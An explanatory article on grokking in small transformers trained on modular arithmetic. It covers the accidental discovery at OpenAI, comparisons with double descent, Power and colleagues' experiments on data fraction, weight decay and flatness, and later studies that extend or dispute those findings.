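# The accidental discovery of grokking in small algorithmic training runs

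## Training curves, overfitting and the usual stopping point

Grokking is delayed generalization in a neural network. The network first memorizes its training examples, then scores near chance on unseen ones for a long time, and finally, if training continues, learns the rule behind them. Researchers at OpenAI discovered the effect by accident around 2021, after a run on small arithmetic tasks went on far past its intended end. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described and named it in *Grokking*. Their networks were small enough that the experiments can be repeated quickly on a single graphics processor.

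The finding surprised people because a network in the long middle stage looked finished, and researchers normally stopped such runs, with good reason.

### How a network trains

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the formula's outputs match a set of examples with known answers. Researchers set some examples aside before training and use them only to test the network. Power and colleagues call these held-out examples the validation set; other papers call them the test set. A network that answers the held-out examples correctly generalizes, while one that is near-perfect on its training examples but near chance on the held-out ones has only memorized.

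Accuracy is the share of examples that the network answers correctly, while loss also depends on how confident the network is. The network assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the usual loss for such tasks, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct one. With 97 possible answers, a network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of ln 97, about 4.6. If it assigns 99% to the correct answer, the loss is 0.01. If it is confident in a wrong answer and assigns only 0.1% to the correct one, the loss is 6.9, worse than for an even spread. Held-out loss can therefore climb for a long time while held-out accuracy stays flat, and training loss keeps falling after training accuracy has reached 100%.

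In each optimization step, the computer takes a batch of training examples, works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss on them, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Researchers usually fix the number of steps, called the optimization budget, in advance. Most of the runs by Power and colleagues had a budget of 100,000 steps with batches of up to 512 equations. Even these planned runs were long, at nearly 11,000 epochs for a training set of about 4,700 equations.

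Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at every training step. With the settings that Power and colleagues used most, the cut was 0.1% per step, so a weight that no training example pushed back up would halve in about 700 steps. This favors solutions with small weights. The shrinking continues after training accuracy reaches 100%, so the network can keep changing.

The networks in these experiments were transformers, the type behind today's large language models. A transformer turns each symbol in a sequence into a list of numbers, then combines information from different positions, layer by layer, to predict the next symbol. The transformer that Power and colleagues trained was tiny by the standards of language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that turn symbols into numbers.

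### Addition on a clock with 97 hours

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping the remainder. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) explains it with a clock, which has a modulus of 12, so five hours after 8 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. Power and colleagues mostly used a modulus of 97, which is like a clock with 97 hours numbered 0 to 96. On that clock 60 + 50 is 13, because 110 is one full turn plus 13.

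Addition modulo 97 can be laid out as a table, with the numbers 0 to 96 along the top and down the side and each cell holding the sum of its row and column. Each of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells is one equation. Power and colleagues trained on a random share of the equations, called the data fraction, and kept the rest for validation. They compare the task to solving a Sudoku, since the network has to fill in the blank cells from the ones it has. With half of the table used for training, about 4,700 cells stay blank. Random guessing would get one in 97 of these right, which is about 1%, or 48 cells.

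The network receives each of the 97 numbers as a separate symbol without digits, so nothing in the input marks 5 as closer to 6 than to 80. The network has to learn any such structure from the equations. To give readers a feel for this, Power and colleagues printed one of their tables in English, Hebrew and Greek letters and invited them to guess the operation.

Memorization and generalization are unusually easy to tell apart in a task like this. A network that has memorized thousands of labelled photographs will get some new ones right because they resemble the old ones, but a memorized answer for one cell of the table is mostly useless for another. Addition is a partial exception because a + b and b + a have the same answer, so a network that ignored the order could fill some blanks by copying the answer from the cell with the two numbers swapped. Division, another of the operations, has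 no such shortcut. Every answer is also exact, and the researcher can list every possible question.

### Overfitting, and when to stop

Overfitting means fitting the examples too closely. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) illustrate it in *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* by fitting polynomials to points from a cubic curve, with a little random error added to each point. A straight line misses many of the points, while a cubic does well. As the degree of the polynomial rises further, the curve fits the given points better but predicts worse between them, until it passes through every point, errors included, and is useless for predicting anything else.

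The standard lesson was that a model should be just complex enough to capture the pattern. Error on new data should follow a U-shaped curve as model size increases, with the best model at the bottom. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) quote the corollary from a leading textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". They add that this view was still widely accepted.

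Practitioners applied the same picture to training time. The network first learns patterns that hold for new data, then starts to fit the quirks of its training set, so that held-out error rises. The remedy is early stopping, which means setting aside a validation set, measuring the loss on it at intervals, and ending the run (or going back to the best saved weights) once that loss stops improving. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017), which proposes an alternative, still describes this monitoring of validation loss as arguably the gold standard. Early stopping also saves money, since waiting longer uses more computer time and tends to bring little improvement on ordinary tasks.

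A run on arithmetic modulo 97 can reach 100% training accuracy while validation accuracy is still 1%. The network then has no training mistakes left to correct. If validation loss has been climbing, an early-stopping rule would already have ended the run, and no earlier version of the network would be better, because validation accuracy never rose above chance. In 2020 the sensible response was to end the run and start a new one with more data, a smaller network or stronger weight decay.

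### What researchers already knew against this view

Some results had already conflicted with the textbook account. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. The labels no longer had any relation to the images, yet an image-recognition network of about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% training accuracy with no change to its training settings. It scored 9.78% on test images, about chance for ten classes. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on the test images, without weight decay or any other explicit safeguard against overfitting. Adding weight decay alone raised the test score to 86.03%.

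Researchers could therefore infer almost nothing about a network's performance on new data from a perfect training score. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from these random-label results when it asks why networks that can memorize arbitrary labels generalize at all.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues, though, would have misled someone looking at a stalled arithmetic run. With labels that had no pattern, they had got the same curve: a perfect training score and chance-level accuracy on everything else. Power and colleagues make the same comparison for a few operations that never generalized within the training budget, writing that to such a network "the data is effectively random."

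Zhang and colleagues also tested whether early stopping could improve test accuracy. On CIFAR-10 they saw no potential benefit. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, they trained a bigger network without data augmentation (the practice of adding altered copies of the training images), and its best test accuracy during training was 3 to 5 percentage points above its final one. Those figures are upper bounds on the benefit, since they chose the best moment by looking at the test set itself. Neither result gave a reason to keep training in the hope of better test accuracy.

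Belkin and colleagues then found that the U-shaped curve was only the first half of a longer one, which they named double descent. In one experiment they fitted a simple two-layer model to 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied its number of adjustable features. Test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough capacity to fit every image but no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell again, below its earlier minimum. Their explanation is that a model with more capacity than it needs can fit the data in many ways, and the usual training methods tend to find a fit with small coefficients, which is smoother and predicts better. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* reports a challenge to this curve from Alicia Curth, a statistics researcher at Cambridge, and her colleagues,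 who argue that the second descent comes from counting parameters as if each one added the same complexity.

This result was about model size, not training time, but a passing remark by Belkin and colleagues is relevant to the forgotten run. They listed early stopping among the reasons nobody had noticed the second descent earlier, since people ended training as soon as the estimated test error failed to improve, which made the peak hard to observe.

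*Deep Double Descent* (2019), by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, the full paper behind the curve-fitting example, extended the finding to training time a year later. They trained image networks for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 after giving a fixed share of the training images a wrong label, 20% in one case. For a large network, test error fell, rose around the time that training error approached zero, and then fell again. To compare model size and training time on one scale, they defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit with close to zero error. They used 10% error as the cutoff, which they admit is a rule of thumb. Longer training raises effective model complexity, and test error rises when it roughly equals the number of training examples. A large network can pass this point with more training, and its test error then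 falls again. A medium-sized network that can only just fit its data never gets past it, so stopping early is still better.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the paper, worked at OpenAI, which published its own post on the result, *Deep double descent*. The post states, "There is a regime where training longer reverses overfitting." So before grokking was discovered there, OpenAI had published evidence that a run can recover after it seems to have gone wrong.

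That evidence was a weak reason to keep an arithmetic run going, however. In the summary of their experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues report a second descent over training time only where they had added wrong labels, and not on clean images or clean translation data. They argue that wrong labels merely stand in for a harder problem, which may be right, but a table of modular sums contains no wrong answers. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020) also notes that, as far as was known, researchers had seen this second descent in test error but not in test loss, the measure usually used for early stopping. Its own experiments, which kept training loss from falling to zero, did show it in test loss.

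The late gains were modest too. With 10% wrong labels, the networks of Nakkiran and colleagues could finish with somewhat lower test error than at their first low point. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that the end of training gives the best result only at intermediate levels of label noise. With few wrong labels, the bump in the curve is no larger than ordinary jitter, and with many, stopping early at the first low point is better. Power and colleagues similarly write that practitioners were used to small improvements in validation accuracy after validation loss had stopped falling, and thought of double descent as unusual.

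Researchers still argue over whether grokking and double descent are the same thing, but their accuracy curves looked very different. In double descent, image networks became fairly accurate on unseen pictures early in training, then got worse, then recovered. A network learning arithmetic modulo 97 had no such early rise, and its accuracy on unseen examples stayed at 1% until it grokked.

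## The run left on during a vacation at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers first saw a network make this late jump because someone forgot to stop a training run. The most direct account comes from Alethea Power, first author of the grokking paper, who told the story in a short talk at OpenAI's San Francisco office on September 14, 2022. Girl Geek X (2022), which runs networking events for women in technology, hosted the event with OpenAI and published the transcript.

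Power explained that networks learning mathematics often only memorize, like a child who answers "10" to "six plus four" without knowing how to add. The team had seen this many times. "Well then one day we got lucky and by lucky I mean forgetful," Power said. A coworker went on vacation and forgot to stop an experiment of this kind. When he came back a week later, the network had kept training and had learned the task.

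Power used the story to encourage people with no background in AI to apply to OpenAI, in a talk titled *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try Try Again*. The network that kept going stood for Power's own route into the field. Power was also describing a colleague's mistake well over a year after it happened. But Power worked on the same team, co-wrote the paper and told the story in OpenAI's office with other employees in the room. The outline is probably right, though a detail such as the length of the vacation may not be exact.

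### Three accounts of the accident

In March 2024, MIT Technology Review reported that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, two of Power's co-authors, had accidentally left some of their experiments running for days instead of hours, and returned to find that the experiments had worked. In April, Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* quoted Power's talk, repeated the vacation story, and added that the rest of the team had seen the result through automatic testing.

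| | Power's talk, as published by Girl Geek X | MIT Technology Review | Quanta Magazine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who left it running | One coworker, no name | Burda and Edwards | One team member, no name |
| What was running | One experiment, on addition, division or another task | Several experiments on adding two numbers | One network, on addition modulo 97 |
| Why it went on | He went on vacation and forgot to stop it | An accident, with no mention of a vacation | The team member went on vacation and forgot to stop it |
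| How long | A week | Days instead of hours | No length |
| Who noticed | The coworker, on his return | The pair, on their return | The rest of the team, through automatic testing |

In all three accounts, nobody planned the extra training, the network had memorized its examples and looked finished, and it later answered unseen equations correctly. Most of the differences are easy to reconcile. A week is consistent with a matter of days, and one forgotten run could have belonged to a project that Burda and Edwards shared. The rest of the team could have seen the test scores before their colleague came back, although Quanta Magazine gives no source for that detail.

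Public accounts don't settle who forgot the run. Power mentioned one coworker without giving a name, while MIT Technology Review names two people. The later Communications of the ACM article *Training Neural Networks to Grok* says only that the team accidentally left its model to train for much longer. Welch Labs could not reach the OpenAI team for comment on the origin story for *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025), its video about a network that grokked. The video refers viewers to a recording in which the story is told.

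Power and colleagues do not mention the accident in their 2022 paper, even in its appendix. They present the long runs as ordinary experiments with a stated optimization budget. The paper's best-known graph shows a network learning division modulo 97. It comes from a run that they deliberately gave a million steps to show how late generalization can begin, not from the forgotten run. None of the accounts gives the forgotten run's settings or number of steps.

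### When it happened

Power and colleagues presented the finding before the full paper appeared in January 2022. They wrote a first version for a workshop on mathematical reasoning at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. The workshop took place on May 7, 2021, according to ICLR's *The Role of Mathematical Reasoning in General Artificial Intelligence*. The Math-AI workshop's *Call for Papers* (2021) limited submissions to four pages and set deadlines of February 26 for submissions and April 12 for final versions.

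The paper is number 20 in the Math-AI workshop's *Accepted Papers*, under its current title, and its abstract already contains the word "grokking". The team created a public repository for its code on April 12, the day the final versions of the papers were due, according to *OpenAI Grok Curve Experiments*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software.

The accident therefore happened before April 12, 2021, and almost certainly before February 26, since the paper is named after the finding. The team probably needed some weeks to repeat the result and write it up.

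The earliest possible date is harder to establish, and Power's career is the best clue. OpenAI (2020) lists Power among that year's participants in its Scholars program, which paid relative newcomers to study deep learning and complete a project. Power joined the program about three weeks before the pandemic and only afterwards took a job on the team trying to teach networks to reason and do mathematics. On its page about the Scholars' final projects, OpenAI promised news of the next class "this fall", so the projects were finished before autumn 2020.

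Power also said that the paper came out about a year after the move to the mathematics team. A year before the workshop was the middle of 2020, which fits the end of the Scholars program, and a year before the full paper was early 2021. If Power was already on the team when the coworker went on vacation, as "one of my coworkers" suggests, the accident happened between the middle of 2020 and February 2021. It could have happened earlier if Power joined the project afterwards, and MIT Technology Review reports that Burda and Edwards brought in colleagues to study what they had found.

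Pearce and colleagues, who work at Google, date the discovery to 2021. The workshop paper did appear that year, and the accident may have happened then too. In March 2024, MIT Technology Review dated it to "two years ago", which would be early 2022, when the full paper was released. By then the forgotten run was at least nine months in the past, and Vedant Misra, one of the five authors, had changed employers. The workshop version lists him at OpenAI, while the 2022 version lists him at Google, with a footnote saying he did the work at OpenAI.

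### How an oversight became a finding

According to MIT Technology Review, Burda and Edwards wanted to know how many sums a network has to see before it can add any two numbers. Researchers can test this by training networks on smaller and smaller shares of the table until they fail. Power and colleagues write that earlier work on arithmetic and similar tasks had mostly given networks unlimited examples, and often tested whether they could handle longer inputs.

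A search for the minimum amount of training data puts many runs close to the border between success and failure, where the team later found that grokking typically happens. When a network trains on a much larger share of the table, its accuracy on unseen equations rises more or less together with its training accuracy, so researchers who used plenty of data could have left every run on for a week without seeing anything odd.

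The accident also changed how the team could describe the amount of data a network needs. If a network trained on a third of the table had memorized its equations but still scored 1% on the others after a few hours, the natural conclusion before the accident was that a third of the table was too little. Afterwards, the team also had to specify how long the network could train, so Power and colleagues report which data fractions are enough within a given optimization budget.

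The run was also small enough to overlook. Its network was presumably about as tiny as the one in the paper. A run that used hundreds of processors would have cost enough for someone to ask about it within days. None of the accounts mentions cost, so this is an inference, but it would explain why nobody stopped the run for a week.

The run cannot have had a short optimization budget or an early-stopping rule, since either would have ended it long before the coworker came back. Power's phrase "forgot to stop it" suggests that someone had to end the run by hand. If the coworker meant it to last five hours, a full week gave the network more than 30 times the intended number of steps.

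The computer tested the network on both the training and held-out examples throughout training, so the team could go back over the whole run. Power compared the held-out examples to pop quizzes that researchers can repeat every few minutes, because the network has no memory of them. Power said accuracy on the quizzes stayed at zero while the loss kept getting worse, and that much later the loss came down and accuracy rose to 100%.

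If the coworker had tested the network only once, at the end, he would have found that it could do the task. He might have concluded that it simply had enough examples or a lucky start. The regular scores ruled that out, because the same network, with the same examples, had looked like a failure for most of the run.

A sudden jump in an unattended run can have a more ordinary cause, such as a fault in the program. If the program had crashed and restarted with a new random split between training and held-out equations, the network would have trained on some of the equations it was later tested on, and its score could have jumped for that reason alone.

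The team took precautions against errors of this kind. Power said they recreated the effect many times, on a wide variety of tasks, and saw the same behavior in "two completely independent implementations". A mistake in one program is unlikely to appear in another that shares no code with it. Power did not explain who wrote the two programs or how they differed, and the paper does not mention the second one, so the only evidence for this check is Power's statement.

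Public evidence supports grokking whether or not the vacation story is accurate in every detail. For nearly all the published experiments, Power and colleagues trained three networks at each data fraction, each from a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run). For one set of experiments, they trained seven. Quanta Magazine reports that the result held up on different tasks and networks, and that researchers outside OpenAI have since replicated it.

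### The name

"Grok" is a Martian word in Robert Heinlein's 1961 science-fiction novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. The definition that Power read to the audience begins, "To understand so thoroughly that the observer becomes a part of the observed".

When Power and colleagues looked inside a network that had learned addition modulo 97, they found that it had arranged the numbers in a circle, like the hours on a clock, though nobody had told it that the numbers wrap around. Power described this figuratively, saying the network "became the knowledge it was trying to get." Their paper includes a picture of the circle. They saw such clear structure only in some networks, and more often in those trained with weight decay.

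They did not explain the name in the paper or mention Heinlein, and they used the word in two slightly different ways. In the abstract, a network groks a pattern when its accuracy on unseen examples goes from chance to perfect, which "can happen well past the point of overfitting". In the list of contributions, grokking means only a rise that comes late. Later researchers, including Pearce and colleagues, have mostly used the second meaning.

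A learning curve that stays flat for a long time and then suddenly improves does not always show grokking. Power and colleagues point to a similar curve from 2015, on a different algorithmic task, in work on adding random noise to training. They call it only "grok-like" because the network there struggled with optimization, meaning it had trouble fitting its training examples.

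## The controlled experiments of 2021 and 2022

The forgotten run was only one example of a network learning a rule very late. Power and colleagues then carried out a large set of planned runs on small tables of equations to find out how often this happens, on which tasks, and what makes the delay longer. They fixed the length of each run in advance.

### Tables of numbers and of rearrangements

Most of the tables use arithmetic modulo 97. The operations include addition, subtraction and division. Dividing by a nonzero number always gives a whole number because 97 is prime. On a clock with 97 hours, 5 divided by 3 is 34, since 34 × 3 = 102, which is one full turn plus 5. Other tables use polynomials in two numbers, x and y, from x² + y² to x³ + xy² + y. One table gives x divided by y if y is odd, and x minus y if y is even.

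The rest use S5, the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, instead of numbers. Doing one rearrangement and then another has the same effect as some single rearrangement, which mathematicians call the product of the two. The order matters, as it does in division. The full table of products has 120 × 120 = 14,400 cells, and the team made its most detailed measurements on this table.

The network receives an equation as a sequence of five symbols: x, the operation, y, the equals sign and the answer. Each number and each rearrangement has its own symbol. Only the answer counts toward the loss.

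### The network and its settings

All the experiments used the same small transformer, with two layers of width 128 and four attention heads. The width is the length of the list of numbers representing each symbol inside the network. An attention head passes information from one position in the sequence to another, so the network can use both x and y when it predicts the answer.

For most runs the team used AdamW, a common optimizer (the procedure that uses the loss to update the weights). The learning rate, which scales those updates, was 0.001. Weight decay was 1, which at that learning rate cuts each weight by 0.1% per step. The team tuned these settings only on modular addition and S5, and sometimes chose a simple option over a slightly better one. Some of the other operations might have needed less data if the settings had been tuned for them.

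The optimization budget and the number of random seeds varied with the purpose of the experiment.

| Experiment | Budget in steps | Optimizer | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing operations and training settings | 100,000 | AdamW with weight decay, except where the team was testing alternatives | 3 |
| Timing how long S5 products take at different data fractions | 500,000 | AdamW with weight decay | 7 |
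| Showing how late generalization can come, on division modulo 97 | 1,000,000 | Adam, without weight decay | 3 |

### A million steps of division

In the division run shown in the paper's best-known graph, the network trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations (97 values of x times 96 values of y, since y cannot be zero). Its training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its validation accuracy barely changed until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000, after roughly 110,000 passes through the training equations.

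Power and colleagues give two slightly different accounts of this delay. In the main text, they write that validation accuracy began to rise above chance only after 1,000 times as many steps as the network needed to fit its training data. According to the graph's caption, the rise began after closer to 100 times as many steps and ended after roughly 1,000 times as many. The caption is probably more accurate, because the validation loss also turned downward at about step 100,000.

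Accuracy rose less suddenly than it appears to on the plot, because the horizontal axis is logarithmic. On that axis, the stretch from 100,000 to a million steps is as wide as the stretch from 100 to 1,000. The rise took up most of the steps in the run.

Validation loss began to increase at about step 100, before the network had finished memorizing the training data, and kept increasing until about step 100,000.

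Besides raising the budget tenfold, the team turned off weight decay, the measure that helped most in their other experiments. They call the result "dramatic" in the caption and "typical" in the text. Delayed generalization was typical of all the operations when the training set was close to the smallest that worked, but a delay this long came from the special settings. The run also showed that a network can grok without weight decay, which any explanation of the delay has to allow for.

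### A similar curve from 2015

Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, published the curve that the team called "grok-like". They added random noise to each training step, reducing the amount over the run. Their co-author Ilya Sutskever later co-wrote the OpenAI paper on double descent.

They tried this on networks including Neural Programmer, which answers questions about tables of numbers by choosing a series of built-in operations such as "greater than" and "count". On tables with a single column, 1 of 216 runs reached 100% test accuracy without noise, and 9 of 216 did with it. Power and colleagues do not say which curve they mean, but it is probably in the 2015 paper's only graph of results, which is for Neural Programmer on tables with five columns.

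The 2015 networks' trouble fitting their training examples was clearest in a 20-layer network for recognizing handwritten digits that started with all its weights at zero. Its best run scored 11.4% without noise, about chance for ten digits, and 94.5% with noise, which got training moving. A graph of test accuracy alone could look much the same for such a network and for one that groks, so telling them apart would require the training accuracy.

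### Less data, longer wait

Training on less data usually lowers a network's final accuracy, but on these tables, within a certain range, reducing the fraction of equations used for training only made the networks take longer to reach 100% accuracy on unseen equations.

Power and colleagues trained networks on different fractions of the S5 multiplication table and recorded the median number of steps until validation accuracy first reached 99%. When the training set was around 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the table (144 equations) raised that median by 40–50%.

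These increases compound. Going from 30% to 25% involves five of them, which multiply the time by about 5.4 (1.4⁵) at the lower rate and 7.6 (1.5⁵) at the higher one. If the networks needed 20,000 steps at 30%, they would need about 108,000 to 152,000 at 25%. A researcher who stopped at the usual limit of 100,000 steps would record success at 30% and failure at 25%.

The time to memorize stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout and tended to fall as the training set shrank, so almost all of the extra training time came after memorization. The team saw a similar exponential pattern on every operation that the networks could learn, and suggested that researchers could use it to make up for less data with more computing time. They left open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of data.

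A later experiment found a much gentler slope. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, set up 384 combinations of settings for simpler networks without attention, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. He fitted one formula to the time T that a network needed to reach 95% test accuracy:

T ∝ H^−0.27 · D^−2.04 · η^−0.50 · λ^−0.64

Here H is the network's width, D the data fraction, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Doubling the data makes generalization come about four times sooner, while doubling the width speeds it up only about 1.2 times. By this formula, cutting the data fraction from 30% to 25% multiplies the time to generalization by about 1.45, far less than the 5 to 8 times that the 2022 figures imply.

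The two results mostly cover different data fractions. Kataria tried 30%, 50%, 70% and 97%, so he had no runs in the range where the 2022 team saw the steepest rise. He also fitted the formula only to the 297 runs that generalized within 150,000 steps. Leaving out the 59 slowest runs, which had not generalized by then, makes the slope look flatter. His formula describes the effect of data fairly well when there is plenty of it, but poorly close to the minimum.

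The delay depends on model size as well as the data fraction. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the modular division table. The smallest could not learn the task. Somewhat larger ones generalized without delay, even when the researchers estimated that they had room to memorize the whole training set. All ten networks of a given size memorized before generalizing only when that size was above a certain threshold.

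To see why, they measured how long networks of each size took to memorize an equally large table of random answers. Small networks took longer to memorize the table than to learn division, so they learned the rule before they could memorize the answers. As networks got larger, memorization time fell faster than the time to learn the rule. The delay appeared roughly where the two times crossed, though with a consistent offset. The researchers extended the fitted curves to larger tables and predicted that above a modulus of about 168, no size of network would grok every time. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried did. A researcher who happened to use a small enough network or a large enough table in 2021 might have seen no delay.

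In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to measure data as a share of the table. They studied modular addition in the early phase of training, when a network behaves approximately like a much simpler model with fixed features. They proved that in this phase, a model that treats the symbols as interchangeable cannot do well on the whole table unless it has seen at least some constant fraction of it. Networks eventually leave this phase and can then do better.

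### Which operations the networks learned

For each operation, Power and colleagues plotted the best validation accuracy reached within 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs, against the fraction of data used for training. An average of 67% can come from two runs that reached 100% and one that stayed near 0%.

Operations that looked more complicated needed more data, as did operations in which the order of x and y matters. Subtraction needed more than addition, and x² + xy + y² + x needed more than x² + xy + y², which stays the same when x and y are swapped. The team thought this might depend partly on the type of network, because a transformer can easily learn a symmetric rule by ignoring the information it receives about each symbol's position.

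Subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data, although division seems much harder to a person. This is because multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime is equivalent to addition. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which covers every number except zero, so each of these numbers can be identified by its place in the list. The numbers 2 and 6 are in places 2 and 3, which add to 5, and the number in place 5 is their product, since 2 × 6 = 12, which is 5 modulo 7. Division works the same way, with subtraction instead of addition. For a network that sees only unrelated symbols, division modulo 97 (leaving out zero) is therefore the same table as subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed.

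The networks still generalized on the mixed rule for odd and even y, which has no such tidy structure because x plays a different role depending on y.

The networks never generalized on x³ + xy² + y, even when trained on 95% of the table, which left about 470 equations unseen. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) sorts modular functions into those that networks learn easily, those that take a lot of data and time, and those that the kinds of networks tried so far do not learn at all. It leaves a precise definition of the difference between these groups as an open problem.

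*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) hypothesizes that standard networks will learn any operation of the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), where each number goes through its own function, the results are added, and a third function gives the answer. Addition fits this form directly, and multiplication fits if each number is replaced by its position in a list of powers. The operation x³ + xy² + y (mod 97) does not fit. When x = 0, it reduces to y, so each of the 97 answers appears exactly once in that row of the table. If an operation of the proposed form has one such row, every row must contain each answer exactly once. But when x = 1, the operation becomes 1 + y² + y, which equals 1 for both y = 0 and y = 96.

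The form cannot be a requirement, because the 2022 networks learned the mixed rule, which does not fit it either. The authors tested the hypothesis in experiments but did not prove it. They also calculated weights by hand for a network that computes arbitrary modular polynomials, including ones that trained networks had failed on. A network can therefore compute these operations even though training fails to produce the weights for them.

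In the 2022 result, "never" means only "not within 100,000 steps," the limit for these comparisons. The division run in the famous graph had barely begun to improve by that point.

### Weight decay, noise and the learning rate

The team compared training settings on S5 products with the 100,000-step budget. Networks reached 100% training accuracy within 1,000 to 10,000 steps under every setting, so the settings differed only in how much data a network needed to generalize.

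Weight decay made by far the biggest difference, more than halving the amount of data needed compared with most of the other settings. Power and colleagues also tried a version that pulls the weights toward their starting values instead of toward zero, which helped less. They concluded that small weights suit these tasks, but that this explains only part of the benefit.

Kataria later found that weight decay also affected whether networks generalized within 150,000 steps. Nearly all of his networks did so at a strength of 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Some networks therefore generalized at 0.1, as did the 2022 division run, which had no weight decay and needed far more than 150,000 steps. Both results contradict his claim that generalization is suppressed below a strength of about 1, however long training lasts.

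Randomness in training also helped networks generalize. Computing each step from a small batch of equations made the updates vary slightly, and the team could add further noise to the weights or the updates. Networks trained without this randomness still generalized to some extent when they were trained on a large share of the table.

The networks generalized only when the learning rate fell within a window less than a factor of ten wide. A researcher who picked a value outside it would have seen only memorization.

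### Flat and sharp solutions

The benefit of noise suggested a reason for the delay. Some settings of the weights that fit the training data are flat, meaning that small changes hardly affect the loss, while others are sharp, meaning that small changes increase it greatly. Researchers have long associated flat solutions with better performance on new data. Power and colleagues conjectured that noise slowly pushes a network out of a sharp, memorizing solution and toward a flatter or simpler one that generalizes.

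*Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets* reports a preliminary test on networks trained from different seeds on S5 products. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, chosen so that about half reached high validation accuracy. The rank correlation between the sharpness of a network's solution and its validation accuracy was −0.80, meaning that networks with sharper solutions tended to have lower accuracy.

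The correlation is strong, but it comes from a single task, and the team measured the networks only after half of them had generalized. Generalizing may have made those networks flatter, rather than flatness causing them to generalize.

Later papers disagree on this point. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) follows the 2022 setup and reports that solutions become much flatter close to when generalization begins. It argues that flatness is necessary for generalization.

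Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested whether flatness causes generalization. He trained small transformers on modular addition with sharpness-aware minimization, which at each step lowers the worst loss found close to the current weights and so steers toward flat solutions. With this method alone, the networks reached very flat solutions but only memorized the training data. Networks trained with weight decay alone generalized, and adding sharpness-aware minimization made them generalize up to four times sooner, counted in passes through the data, though each pass takes more computation. He also found that sharp solutions often generalize, which is evidence that generalization does not require flatness.

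His results hold for one family of optimizers, but they are the best evidence so far on the 2022 conjecture. Flatness seems to speed up a change that something else must trigger.

### Training sets with wrong answers

The team also corrupted some training sets by replacing the answers to up to 3,000 randomly chosen equations with answers from other equations. They left the validation equations unchanged.

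They had imagined two outcomes. A network might learn the rule and ignore the wrong answers, or it might fit the wrong answers and fail to generalize because a rule plus thousands of exceptions is too complicated. Every network reached 100% training accuracy at some point, wrong answers included, and took about as long as with clean data. The networks failed to generalize only when there were many wrong answers. With up to 1,000, they generalized almost as well as before. In a training set of about 4,700 equations, 1,000 wrong answers would be more than a fifth.

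Power and colleagues took this as further evidence that their networks had far more capacity than they needed to memorize all the training data. They report only that training accuracy reached 100% at some point, so it is unclear whether the networks still remembered the wrong answers after they generalized.

### Circles, clusters and open questions

The network's last layer holds a list of 128 numbers for each possible answer. The team used t-SNE to see how a trained network had arranged the answers. This method plots each list as a point in two dimensions, generally placing similar lists close together.

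To show the circle that the numbers form in modular addition, the researchers drew a line from each number to the one 8 higher. Starting from 0, the line runs through 8, 16 and so on up to 96, wraps around to 7, and passes through all 97 numbers before returning to 0. In other networks the arrangement looked more like a cylinder.

For S5, the 120 rearrangements of five objects, the points fell into clusters of ten. One can get from any member of a cluster to any other by rotating or reflecting a pentagon whose corners are the five objects. The network received the rearrangements as 120 unrelated symbols and grouped them in a way that mathematicians would recognize.

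These pictures came from selected networks, and t-SNE can distort overall shapes, so on their own they are at most suggestive. Power and colleagues hoped similar pictures might one day give mathematicians ideas about objects they do not yet understand.

The team was also unsure whether grokking was a new phenomenon. They thought it might be distinct from double descent, partly because the second fall in validation loss came so late, in some runs tens of thousands of passes after training loss had become very small. Beyond the remark about small weights, they had no explanation for why weight decay helped so much.

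The researchers also did not work out how a network gets from the symbols for 60 and 50 to the symbol for 13, so they could not tell whether anything useful was happening inside the network while its validation accuracy stayed at 1%.

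## Reverse-engineering a network that learned modular addition

Neel Nanda trained a small network until it grokked addition modulo 113, then worked out from its weights how it gets from the symbols for two numbers to the symbol for their sum. He had left the AI company Anthropic a few months earlier and was doing research on his own. He published his results in August 2022, seven months after the OpenAI team's full paper, and announced them in *Interlude*, a short post on his blog.

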